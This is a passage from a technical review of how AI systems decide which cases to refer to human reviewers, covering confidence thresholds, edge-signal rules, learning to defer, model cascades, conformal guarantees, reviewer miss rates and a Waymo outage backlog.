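
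None of the studies above tests a set of expert rules against a confidence threshold on the same cases with the same number of referrals. The closest studies include only one of the two. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) asks a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and derives a threshold from how bad a missed emergency is relative to an unnecessary referral. It then compares the decisions such thresholds imply with the triage advice models give. This comparison can show whether a model's advice is consistent with its own probabilities, but it does not include expert rules.

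Chemists have compared the two approaches more directly, though their rules measure unfamiliarity rather than danger. Some define the applicability domain by distance from the training data and others, as *PROFIS* notes, by closeness to the boundary between two categories. For example, *Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition* places a compound outside the domain if its predicted probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, which is effectively a confidence threshold. Tetko, Sushko and colleagues (2008) compared several ways of defining the domain for toxicity models and concluded that the spread of the models' predictions, a form of ensemble disagreement, was the most reliable. This is some evidence for using confidence scores to find ordinary errors, but the comparison did not test them on look-alike cases.

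Noora Health's test set could provide the missing comparison between TRACE's rules and a lower confidence threshold. The old system flagged 127 messages and TRACE flagged 192. If the old system had produced a confidence score, the researchers could also have referred the 65 unflagged messages on which it was least confident, to match TRACE's total. To match TRACE's sensitivity, those 65 would have to include 36 of the 64 emergencies the old system missed. A random 65 would include about 14. If the least confident 65 included 36 or more, the rules would offer no advantage in sensitivity over lowering the threshold. If they included about 14, the old system would have been about as confident on the emergencies it missed as on the routine messages, and the rules would add information that the score lacked.

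## Combining confidence, distance and domain signals in one routing rule

A router can use confidence scores, distance scores and edge signals together. Four designs are common, and they need different data.

| Design | How the router decides | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Any-signal rule | Refers a case if at least one signal crosses its own limit | Labelled cases to test each limit |
| Weighted score | Multiplies the signals by weights, adds them up and applies one threshold | Cases that show whether the model was right, if the weights are learned |
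| Learning to defer | Predicts whether the model or the reviewer is more likely to be right | The correct answer and the reviewer's answer for every training case |
| Cascade | Sends low-confidence cases to a stronger model | Labelled cases to set the threshold, and ideally both models' answers to them |

### Refer if any signal fires

Under the any-signal rule, a high confidence score cannot cancel a warning from another signal. COMPOSER, a sepsis model described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (2021), works this way. It makes a prediction only if a patient's data pass a test of similarity to the training data. Its designers tuned that test to favour sensitivity because missing sepsis is far worse than a false alarm.

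In the invented stream of 10,000 cases, a router with a confidence threshold of 0.90 refers 910 cases and misses 90 of the 100 look-alike cases. Suppose the team adds an edge signal that catches 80% of those 90 and flags 5% of the 9,000 clear cases. The router then refers 72 more look-alike cases and 450 clear ones, so referrals rise to 910 + 72 + 450 = 1,432.

| | Threshold of 0.90 | Threshold of 0.99 | 0.90 plus edge signal |
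|---|---|---|---|
| Cases referred | 910 | 3,925 | 1,432 |
| Coverage | 90.9% | 60.75% | 85.7% |
| Look-alike cases missed | 90 | 75 | 18 |
| Extra reviews per extra case caught | – | 201 | 7.25 |

The edge signal does well here because the example assumes it is accurate. When tested, Noora Health's TRACE rules had a similar sensitivity (81%) but also flagged 26% of non-emergency messages.

### The break-even ratio

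Let *H* be the harm that a review prevents when it catches an extreme case, and *R* the cost of one review. Suppose *L* look-alike cases and *N* clear cases pass the confidence threshold, and the edge signal flags a share *s* of the look-alikes and a share *f* of the clear cases. The signal prevents harm worth *sLH* and costs (*sL* + *fN*) × *R*, so it is worth adding when

*H*/*R* > 1 + *fN*/(*sL*).

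In the stream, the right-hand side is 1 + 450/72 = 7.25, so the signal is worth using if the harm from a missed case is more than 7.25 times the burden of a review. The table shows how this ratio changes with a worse signal.

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Extra referrals | Extra cases caught | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 522 | 72 | 7.25 |
| 20% | 5% | 468 | 18 | 26 |
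| 80% | 30% | 2,772 | 72 | 38.5 |
| 20% | 30% | 2,718 | 18 | 151 |

Reviewing cases at random from those that pass the threshold would take 9,090/90 = 101 reviews per look-alike case caught. The formula gives the same figure whenever *s* equals *f*. A signal therefore beats random review only if its sensitivity is higher than its false-alarm rate, and the signal in the last row does worse than random review.

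The break-even ratio depends on both the signal's accuracy and how rare the look-alike cases are. If only nine look-alike cases had passed the threshold, the original signal would have a break-even ratio of 63.5. The ratio also holds only if reviewers recognise every extreme case they see. If they recognise 80% of them, a ratio of 7.25 rises to about 9.

A signal can pass the break-even test and still be a poor choice. With the earlier costs of £5 for a referral and £1,000 for a missed emergency, the ratio of harm to review cost is 200, so even the signal in the last row passes. At that ratio, reviewing all 9,090 accepted cases would also be worthwhile, since it would cost £45,450 and prevent £90,000 of harm. The main benefit of the accurate edge signal is that the team can then reasonably automate the remaining 8,568 cases, because reviewing them would cost £42,840 and prevent only £18,000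 of harm.

The team should judge each new signal by what it adds to the signals already in use. Suppose a distance score flags 10% of the 18 look-alike cases that remain and 5% of the remaining clear cases. The team would have to review about 239 cases for each look-alike case the score catches, which is too many at a ratio of 200. If the team had added the score before the edge signal, it would have needed only 51 reviews for each one.

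### A weighted score

A weighted score can refer a case because of several mild warnings, but low scores on other signals can also offset a serious warning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three signals each run from 0 (routine) to 1 (worrying), and the router refers a case if their average is at least 0.40. A patient with 0.60 for uncertainty, 0.65 for distance and 0 for the edge signal averages 0.42 and goes to a reviewer. The asthma patient might score 0.02 for uncertainty, 0.10 for distance and 1 for the edge signal. That averages 0.37, so the system handles the case automatically. The team can prevent this by giving the edge signal enough weight to trigger a referral by itself, as it does under the any-signal rule.

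Equal weights also do badly when one signal is much better than the others. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) tested several ways to predict whether three small language models had answered exam questions correctly. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.714. Averaging it with the other signals reduced the AUROC to 0.523, close to chance. For the other two models, the AUROC fell less, by 0.007 and 0.035.

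Learning the weights from data can fail too. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested a model that predicts film ratings on ratings made after those in its training data. Without a threshold, its root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error) was 1.027. Dropping the least confident 25% of predictions reduced this to 1.018 when confidence depended on how recent the user's and film's ratings were. When a learned score also used the number of past ratings, the error rose to 1.043, which was worse than with no threshold. A large number of old ratings can make a prediction look reliable even after the user's tastes have changed.

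Learned weights did better in emergency triage. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Triage*, built a model that makes one prediction from the patient's details and vital signs and another from the chief complaint, a short text giving the reason for the visit. It then merges the two. Its confidence score is a learned combination of seven quantities:

- the reliability of the measurements, based on how many of them staff recorded;
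- the reliability of the text, based on its length and how certain a prediction it supports;
- the certainty of the two separate predictions and of the merged one (three quantities);
- the agreement between the two predictions;
- the gap between the two most likely urgency levels.

In training, the penalty for under-triage was three times the penalty for over-triage by the same number of levels. The table compares ways of choosing which 20% of patients to refer. It shows the average penalty on the remaining 80% in two datasets of emergency-department visits.

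| Score used for referral | MIMIC-IV-ED | MC-MED |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.315 | 0.365 |
| SelectiveNet, a network trained to predict and abstain | 0.257 | 0.304 |
| Expected triage penalty | 0.239 | 0.283 |
| CRS-Triage score | 0.208 | 0.247 |

All the rows except SelectiveNet use the same predictions, so they differ only in which patients they refer. On MIMIC-IV-ED, referring a fifth of patients reduced the under-triage rate from 9.6% with no referrals to 4.7% among the accepted patients. The referred patients therefore included about three fifths of those under-triaged. At 80% coverage, leaving out the agreement between predictions raised the penalty from 0.208 to 0.231, and leaving out the reliability measures raised it to 0.249.

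These are substantial gains, but they cover under-triage in general and do not show how many of the most urgent patients were still missed. The urgency levels also come from hospital staff, who make mistakes. The score is best suited to incomplete or contradictory records. An urgent case that looks routine, with a complete record and two reassuring predictions, would still receive high confidence.

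### The Confidence Gate Theorem and "exceptional" cases

The team can check any of these scores on held-out data before using it. Doku's theorem is that accuracy among accepted cases never falls as the threshold rises if and only if the score has no inversion zones. An inversion zone is a band of scores in which the model is right more often than on cases that score above it.

The proof starts from accuracy among all cases above the lower end of a band, which is a weighted average of the accuracy inside the band and the accuracy above it. Raising the threshold past the band removes the cases inside it, which lowers accuracy only if accuracy was higher inside the band than above it. Doku describes the conditions as straightforward and sees their value in the test they provide.

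The invented stream has an inversion zone. If the 45 errors on clear cases are spread evenly, the error rate is 1.0% for scores between 0.90 and 0.99 and 1.7% above 0.99. A team that grouped its held-out cases into bands would notice this and look for the cause. But a score can pass the test and still miss every look-alike case, because the test uses average accuracy.

Doku also tested the idea on 10,000 hospital stays, where a model assigned each patient to one of 12 care pathways. Across five confidence bands, accuracy never fell as confidence rose. It was 34.8% for all patients, 86.4% for the most confident 8%, and 98.6% for the most confident 0.9%. The confidence score ranked the patients well, but the model was too weak to automate many of the assignments.

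In Doku's account, whether a score passes depends on the source of the uncertainty. Structural uncertainty comes from having too little data, for example about a new user, and a simple count of past observations can detect it. Contextual uncertainty comes from changes the model does not observe, such as a shift in taste. On the later film ratings, the error with count-based confidence first fell and then rose as the threshold went up. Disagreement among five models worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001 when Doku dropped the most uncertain quarter. The evidence that contextual uncertainty causes such failures comes mainly from this one film dataset.

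The same paper argues against training a classifier to find "exceptional" cases and intervening on those. Doku defined exceptions as the 5% of training predictions with the largest errors and trained a classifier to recognise them. Its AUROC was about 0.71 on the training data and 0.61–0.62 on three kinds of new data, where the share of predictions with errors that large rose from 5% to between 14% and 16%. Some of the fall in AUROC may be overfitting, since the comparison is with the classifier's own training data, but a classifier with three inputs has little capacity to overfit.

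This is a good argument against a router that learns where its own model used to fail, because those failures change with the data. It is much weaker against edge signals. A rule about repeated inhaler use without relief identifies a medical danger that stays the same when the model's errors change. The rule's sensitivity and false-alarm rate can still change with the patients, so the team has to keep measuring them.

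### Learning when to defer

A learned router can also take the reviewer's abilities into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train one on past cases with three pieces of information: the input, the correct answer and the expert's answer. To minimise the total number of errors, the router should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model:

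max over *y* of P(*y* | *x*) ≤ P(expert is right | *x*).

Their method adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. For each training case, the loss is

−log *p*(correct answer) − *m* × log *p*(defer),

where *m* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore raises the probability of "defer" on cases that the expert gets right. If the expert is right with probability *e*, the ideal outputs are P(*y* | *x*)/(1 + *e*) for each answer and *e*/(1 + *e*) for "defer". When the model's best answer has a 90% chance of being right and the expert's has 95%, the outputs are 0.46 and 0.49, so the router defers.

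Training the classifier and router together can help when the classifier is too simple to handle every case. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where no single straight-line boundary classifies both groups well. If the expert is perfect on one group, joint training lets the classifier fit only the other. A classifier trained separately would fit both groups and might do badly on each.

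The basic rule treats all errors alike, which is a problem when emergencies look routine. In the earlier group of 990 routine cases and 10 emergencies that share a representation, the model answers "routine" every time and is right 99% of the time. Suppose a reviewer would catch all 10 emergencies but raise 20 false alarms, making them right 98% of the time. A router that minimises errors leaves all 1,000 cases to the model. But if a missed emergency costs £1,000, a false alarm £20 and a review £5, the model's errors cost £10,000, while review costs £5,400 including false alarms. A router that minimises cost should therefore send every case to the reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag's general framework allows costs like these.

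Many hospitals cannot retrain the diagnostic systems they buy. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed CoDoC for this situation, and it uses only the confidence score of an existing diagnostic model (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022; a version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023).

1. For a set of past cases, the team collects the model's score, the confirmed diagnosis and the clinicians' decision.
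2. CoDoC estimates how the scores are distributed in each of four groups: patients with and without the disease, each divided by whether the clinicians were right. It smooths these estimates because some groups are small.
3. At each score, it calculates whether the model or the clinicians would do better, using a chosen trade-off between sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared).
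4. The router defers the scores at which the clinicians would do better.

The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two readers examine each image and a third opinion may settle disagreements. Deferring to this process raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% with no meaningful loss of sensitivity, so fewer healthy women would be called back for tests. At another setting, sensitivity rose from 67.6% to 71.0%, while specificity fell by one percentage point. The test used past records, so it could not show how readers would behave if they saw only the referred images.

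CoDoC's results also show the limits of relying on one score. In tuberculosis screening, it improved specificity for three of five commercial systems. The researchers showed that no method of deferring by confidence score could have significantly improved the other two.

### Why learned routers lack extreme examples

Learned routers need examples of the errors they are meant to prevent. CoDoC's main UK training subset contained 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers. If one cancer in 20 were a look-alike case that the model missed (a hypothetical share), the router would have about 12 examples to learn from. The router also needs reviewers' decisions, which screening programmes record for every image. A clinic that already automates most of its messages has no human decisions on those messages.

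A team can add extreme cases from incident reports to the training data, but the router will then overestimate how common such cases are unless the team corrects for the additions. An expert can write an edge signal for a known danger without training examples, though the team still needs cases to test it.

A learned router may not transfer to new material, even when it is trained on plenty of ordinary examples. Nguyen trained classifiers on 1,000 labelled questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam dataset, to predict from a question's text whether a small model would answer correctly. Averaged over three models, their AUROC was 0.662 on similar questions and 0.546 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The token log-probability, which needs no training data, scored 0.681 and 0.782 respectively. The classifiers stopped improving after about 250 to 500 training examples.

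Nguyen's explanation is that the classifier learns which topics are easy in one dataset, while the log-probability reflects how the model generated its own answer. The classifiers were simplified versions of an existing router, RouteLLM, so a stronger classifier might transfer better. Another language model judged most of the MMLU-Pro answers, which adds some noise to the labels.

What information a router uses may matter more than whether the router is trained. In *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a router on a small model's internal activity, using questions from several domains. Its average AUROC was 0.687 on familiar domains and 0.655 on new ones, compared with 0.595 and 0.552 for a router trained on a separate model's representation of the question. Several scores based on output probabilities were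 close to chance, unlike in Nguyen's result. Wu and colleagues were testing their own design, and their results apply to ordinary errors because none of the questions involved danger.

*Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) addresses the possibility that the router itself is poorly fitted. Its router can return both "defer" and "don't defer" when the decision is uncertain. A cautious team could send all such cases to a person.

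### Cascades to a stronger model

A stronger model is usually cheaper than a person, so many systems try it first. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for such a cascade. If calling the stronger model has a cost *c*, measured in the same units as the probability of an error, the system should call it when

P(stronger model is right | *x*) − P(first model is right | *x*) > *c*.

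A confidence threshold uses only the first model's chance of being right. In an invented example with *c* = 0.10, the first model has a 60% chance of being right on case A, and the stronger model has a 62% chance. On case B the chances are 80% and 95%. The best rule calls the stronger model only for case B, where the gain exceeds *c*, but a confidence threshold would send case A first.

The threshold works as well as the best rule if both put cases in the same order. This happens, for instance, when the stronger model is equally likely to be right on every case. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which the threshold can fail:

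- The stronger model is a specialist that does well on only some cases, so the system may send it cases on which it is worse than the first model.
- Some labels are random, so neither model can predict them and the extra calls are wasted.
- The cases differ from the training data, so the first model's confidence no longer reflects its accuracy.

Researchers have found that a small additional model can do significantly better in these situations by predicting how much the stronger model would help. Training it requires labelled cases that both the weaker and stronger models have answered.

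In a cascade, the first model may be too confident to pass on a look-alike case, and the stronger model may make the same mistake. Six models from three companies mostly failed to send the symptoms-only asthma patient to the emergency department, so another model might not have helped. Suppose the edge signal in the stream sends its 522 cases to a stronger model instead of to review, and that model recognises 30% of the look-alikes. It would catch about 22 of the 72 and miss the other 50, raising the total missed from 18 to 68. The model calls may be cheap, but reviews would have caught more of the emergencies.

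### A conformal routing gate

Conformal methods use labelled cases to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) applies one to the choice between a cheap and an expensive language model. The router uses only the question, so it can run before either model does. A logistic regression estimates whether the cheap model is safe to use. The method then chooses the lowest threshold that keeps an upper bound on the failure rate below a limit *α*. This bound is similar to Geifman and El-Yaniv's. The guarantee allows a 10% chance that the true failure rate exceeds *α*.

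The test used Mixtral 8x7B and a version of GPT-4 that cost about 24.5 times as much per question. A "tuned" threshold is one chosen to meet the limit on a separate sample, without a statistical margin.

| Dataset and limit | Method | Share sent to cheap model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), 30% | Conformal | 36.7% | 28.0% |
| | Tuned | 59.6% | 31.7% |
| MMLU (57 subjects), 20% | Conformal | 90.3% | 19.1% |
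| | Tuned | 92.6% | 19.6% |

The conformal threshold met both limits, and on mathematics it did so by sending far fewer questions to the cheap model. These results come from one random split of the data. The method tries many thresholds without the correction that Geifman and El-Yaniv make. The method also relies on the failure rate falling steadily as the threshold rises, which held for more than 99% of steps on both datasets. Uddin and Bauer mention a stricter search that does not need this condition.

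A limit can be impossible to meet with a weak signal. If a share *π* of cases is safe to automate, the router must accept safe cases at least

*C* = (1 − *π*)(1 − *α*) / (*πα*)

times as often as unsafe ones. In the stream, 9,000 clear and 90 look-alike cases pass the confidence threshold. Counting only the look-alikes as unsafe, a limit of one in 1,000 gives *C* ≈ 10. The edge signal lets through 95% of the clear cases and 20% of the look-alikes, a ratio of 4.75, so it cannot meet that limit. It can meet a limit of one in 200, for which *C* ≈ 2.

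For extreme cases, the definition of failure is a bigger concern. Uddin and Bauer count a case as unsafe only if the cheap model is wrong and the expensive one is right. If both are wrong, the case counts as safe because the expensive model would have done no better. This makes sense when the goal is to save money by choosing between two models. But a hospital that used this definition would count emergencies that both models miss as safe to automate. Hospitals should instead base the label on whether a person needs to see the case.

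### What the guarantees assume

The mathematical results behind these designs guarantee different things, and each result depends on assumptions that a team has to check. CRS-Triage has no formal guarantee.

| Result | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag's loss | Minimising it gives the router with the fewest errors | Enough data, a sufficiently flexible model, and experts who behave as they did in training |
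| CoDoC | The best choice of scores to defer, for a chosen trade-off | Accurate estimates of the score distributions |
| Jitkrittum and colleagues' lemma | A confidence threshold is as good as the best cascade rule | Confidence and the benefit of the stronger model rank cases consistently |
| Confidence Gate Theorem | Accuracy never falls as the threshold rises | No inversion zones in the cases the system will receive |
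| Conformal routing gate | The failure rate stays within the limit, with a stated probability | Exchangeable calibration and future cases, and a suitable search for the threshold |

Calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable if shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties. A new device can break this assumption. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (2026) tested sets of possible diagnoses designed to include the right one 90% of the time. The sets included it for 90.4% of images from the original source but only 84.2% of images from a different one. The share of images the system handled itself fell from 32.4% to 11.5%, and accuracy on those images fell from 97.9% to 93.0%. Handling fewer images limited the harm but did not restore the 90% guarantee.

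Treating related samples as independent can also invalidate a guarantee. *PathoSafe* (2026) examined microscope images in which many cells came from the same slide. A guarantee calculated as if every cell were independent held in only 20% of new splits of the data. A hospital could make the same mistake by counting several messages from one patient as separate calibration cases.

An overall guarantee can hold while a subgroup does much worse. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi), prediction sets contained the right answer for 90% of all patients but 82% of a group with few missing values. The team can set a separate limit on the share of emergencies that the router accepts and calibrate it on emergencies alone. The team then needs enough independent emergencies to support the limit. For example, showing a miss rate below 5%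 takes 59 emergencies without a miss.

### Different destinations for ambiguous and extreme cases

The four designs determine whether to refer a case, but the reason for the referral should help determine where the case goes. An ambiguous case often needs more information, as with the patient whose arm went numb twice. A stronger model may resolve others, and many ambiguous cases can wait a few hours. An extreme case needs a person who can recognise the danger and act on it quickly.

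The skin-lesion system similarly separates cases that need a specialist from those in which the prediction is unreliable. An image unlike the training data may only need retaking, while a clear image of a suspicious lesion should go to a dermatologist. An any-signal rule makes these cases easy to tell apart because it records which signal fired. A router that uses a single weighted score has to keep the separate signals as well to preserve this information.

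Suppose all 1,432 referrals in the stream arrive together and ten reviewers spend five minutes on each. They need about 12 hours to finish, and in a mixed queue an emergency waits about six hours on average. If they start with the 522 cases that the edge signal flags, they finish those in about 4 hours 20 minutes, and an emergency among them waits just over two hours on average. The router should also run the edge signal on the 910 low-confidence cases. This adds no reviews, and at the same sensitivity it would move eight of the ten look-alike cases among them to the urgent queue.

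Deferred cases also need their own calibration if a model continues to help with them. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes a medical system that acts on predictions only while the expected share of errors among those it acts on stays within a limit, such as 5%. The patients it defers are harder to diagnose than average, so a list of likely diagnoses calibrated on all patients could omit the correct one too often for this group. The system therefore calibrates separately for deferred patients.

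Routing also changes the mix of cases in the automated group. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026), a model accepted the 25% of digestive-tract images on which it was most confident. Its accuracy rose from 68.3% on all images to 85.2% on the accepted ones, mostly because it cleared normal images correctly. It still missed 39% of the abnormal images it accepted, and expert review of the other 75% of images would not have caught those misses.

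## Running human review and finding the cases that slipped through

A referral prevents harm only if the reviewer recognises the danger. In the invented stream of 10,000 cases, the router that combines a confidence threshold with an edge signal sends 82 of the 100 look-alike cases to reviewers and lets 18 through. If reviewers miss 30% of those 82, about 25 more dangerous cases go unrecognised, which is more than the router let through.

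### Why people miss rare cases

A miss rate of 30% is plausible when the target is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect.

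In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists missed more cancers in their normal work, where cancer is rare, than in a test session where half the mammograms showed it. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. With these added, about 1% of the mammograms in the workload showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six readers in the session. Besides the higher prevalence, the session differed from normal work in that the radiologists knew it was a test.

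Rarity mainly makes people require more evidence before they report a target. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer's impression of each case is a score. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for routine cases and 2 for extreme ones. A reviewer who reports every case scoring above 1 misses 16% of the extreme cases and raises false alarms on 16% of the routine ones. If long runs of routine cases lead the reviewer to raise the threshold to 1.5, misses rise to 31% and false alarms fall to 7%, even though extreme cases look as different from routine ones as before.

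*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change measurably. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Smaller studies reported larger increases in the evidence required, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

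The shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which may strengthen the expectation that the next case is routine too. But Caruso and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who categorised items one at a time, without feedback, shifted the other way and began putting milder items in the rare category. Someone reading patients' messages could shift in either direction, so a team has to measure its own reviewers' misses and false alarms.

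The mix of cases in a queue may therefore affect how well people review it. In the stream, the 522 cases that the edge signal adds include 72 dangerous look-alikes (14%), while the 910 low-confidence cases include 10 (1%). Reviewers who handle the 522 separately see a look-alike in about one of every seven cases, compared with about one in seventeen in a mixed queue. This is a reason to keep an urgent queue, besides the shorter wait.

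Each danger may still be very rare. A nurse who sees an emergency every hour may see an aortic dissection only once in several years. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

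### Seeding the queue with known cases

A team can measure reviewers' misses by adding cases with known answers to the queue, as Evans and colleagues did. The system must intercept decisions on these cases before anyone acts on them. Many countries require airports to use a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-rays of real bags and notifies screeners who spot one that it was artificial.

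*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeding also reduces misses. Volunteers looked for a letter T among Ls, and a tenth of the ordinary images contained one. When the researchers added 50 images that each contained a T and gave feedback after each one, people found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, without more false alarms.

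In a second experiment, people looked for both T and O. When all the added images contained the same letter, people found more of that letter but no more of the other. In a third experiment, four fifths of the added images contained one letter and the rest contained the other. People found 76% of the targets, up from 68%, and eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes similar to the letter they had seen most often.

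A clinic that seeds only asthma cases may therefore improve only its reviewers' detection of asthma. It should rotate through all the dangers it knows about and use cases that look routine, because textbook emergencies have different features. The experiments used letters on a screen, so the benefit may be smaller for people who read patient records. Still, other remedies have done worse. Becker and colleagues cite studies in which the effect persisted even when people had to wait before answering or were shown live which parts of the display they had not looked at. Having a second person check each case has produced mixed results.

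### Deferring to a confident model

A reviewer who sees that the model has labelled an extreme case as routine may accept the label. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

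| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers simulated the product, so these figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice and may not apply to a system in daily use. Other studies had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulation with 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not follow the software's accuracy, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not reliably identify the cases where the software had misled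 them.

Experience reduces this effect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested 20 readers of breast images. An advanced resident's odds of following a wrong estimate were about a tenth of an early-stage resident's. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of earlier studies, also reports that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

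Some professionals defer too little to AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists kept their own decision 86% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but switched only 10% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) found similar scepticism among people who had made their own judgement before they saw advice that contradicted it.

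So the order in which a reviewer sees the information probably matters. When an edge signal flags a case, the team can hide the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded a decision. This loses little, because the signal is meant for cases where the team does not trust the model. The choice is harder for ambiguous cases, where a reviewer who judges first may then dismiss a correct answer from the model.

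### What the referral message should contain

Reviewers also need to know why the router sent them the case. A message such as "high risk, please review" gives them a broad category to look for. In *How did I miss that?* (2017), people searched for specific objects and for members of broad categories at the same time. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific objects. When both kinds were equally common, the difference was smaller: people missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific objects.

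The message to the reviewer should include the signal that fired and the fact that triggered it. For an asthma patient, it could read, "The patient used an inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief. The rule flags three or more uses without full relief." For a low-confidence case, it can give the model's two most likely answers, so the reviewer knows which answers to decide between. For an unfamiliar case, it can show the features that contributed most to the distance score.

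A reviewer can check a fact against the record more easily than they can check a model's explanation. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not reliably prevent people from accepting wrong advice and sometimes increase their trust in it. The message to the reviewer should quote the part of the record that contains the fact. With that quote, the nurse who received TRACE's false alarm about a pregnant woman's breathing could have seen that the woman was asking about her baby's lungs.

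Naming one fact can also lead the reviewer to stop looking after confirming it. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) calls this satisfaction of search and gives the example of a radiologist who finds one abnormality and overlooks a cancer in the other breast. It recommends a fixed search pattern and a systematic second look. A triage form can similarly require a few other checks before the reviewer closes the case.

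### How many cases reviewers can handle

Referring more cases to people does not always improve the combined result, even with unlimited staff. Konuk, Welch and colleagues tested this in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (MICCAI 2024), using ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients. About 14 doctors had assessed each examination. The researchers varied the share of patients the model handled, and each time added its errors on those patients to the doctors' errors on the rest.

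The best combinations of doctors and models did better than either alone. Referring more patients to doctors beyond the best level made the results worse, because doctors made more errors than the model on the patients where it was most confident. The researchers used the same recorded assessments at every level of coverage, so tired or hurried doctors did not cause the decline. The best coverage was 60% or 95%, depending on which of two methods the researchers used to calculate confidence. For unfamiliar hospitals and devices, the best combination required more referrals, so a threshold chosen on old data may not suit a new site.

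The stream can show the same effect. Suppose reviewers wrongly escalate 2% of the clear cases they see. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 sends them 3,000 more clear cases, and they wrongly escalate 60 of these. The model would have made at most 45 errors on the same cases, plus 15 on the extra look-alikes. Even if reviewers recognise all 15 look-alikes, total errors cannot fall and may rise by as many as 45. A team should therefore plot missed emergencies separately from total errors.

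Review capacity can also run out suddenly. Waymo's driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes send remote staff a confirmation request and wait for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to congestion.

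Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that traffic lights began to fail at about noon, and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume, and at about 5.55 pm the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dark signals did not cause all of these stops, and after more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself.

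The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summarised a city hearing about the outage in March 2026. Its *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports a 40-minute delay to an ambulance and at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which conflicts with Waymo's figure of 829 vehicles and may be a count of stops. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to vehicles.

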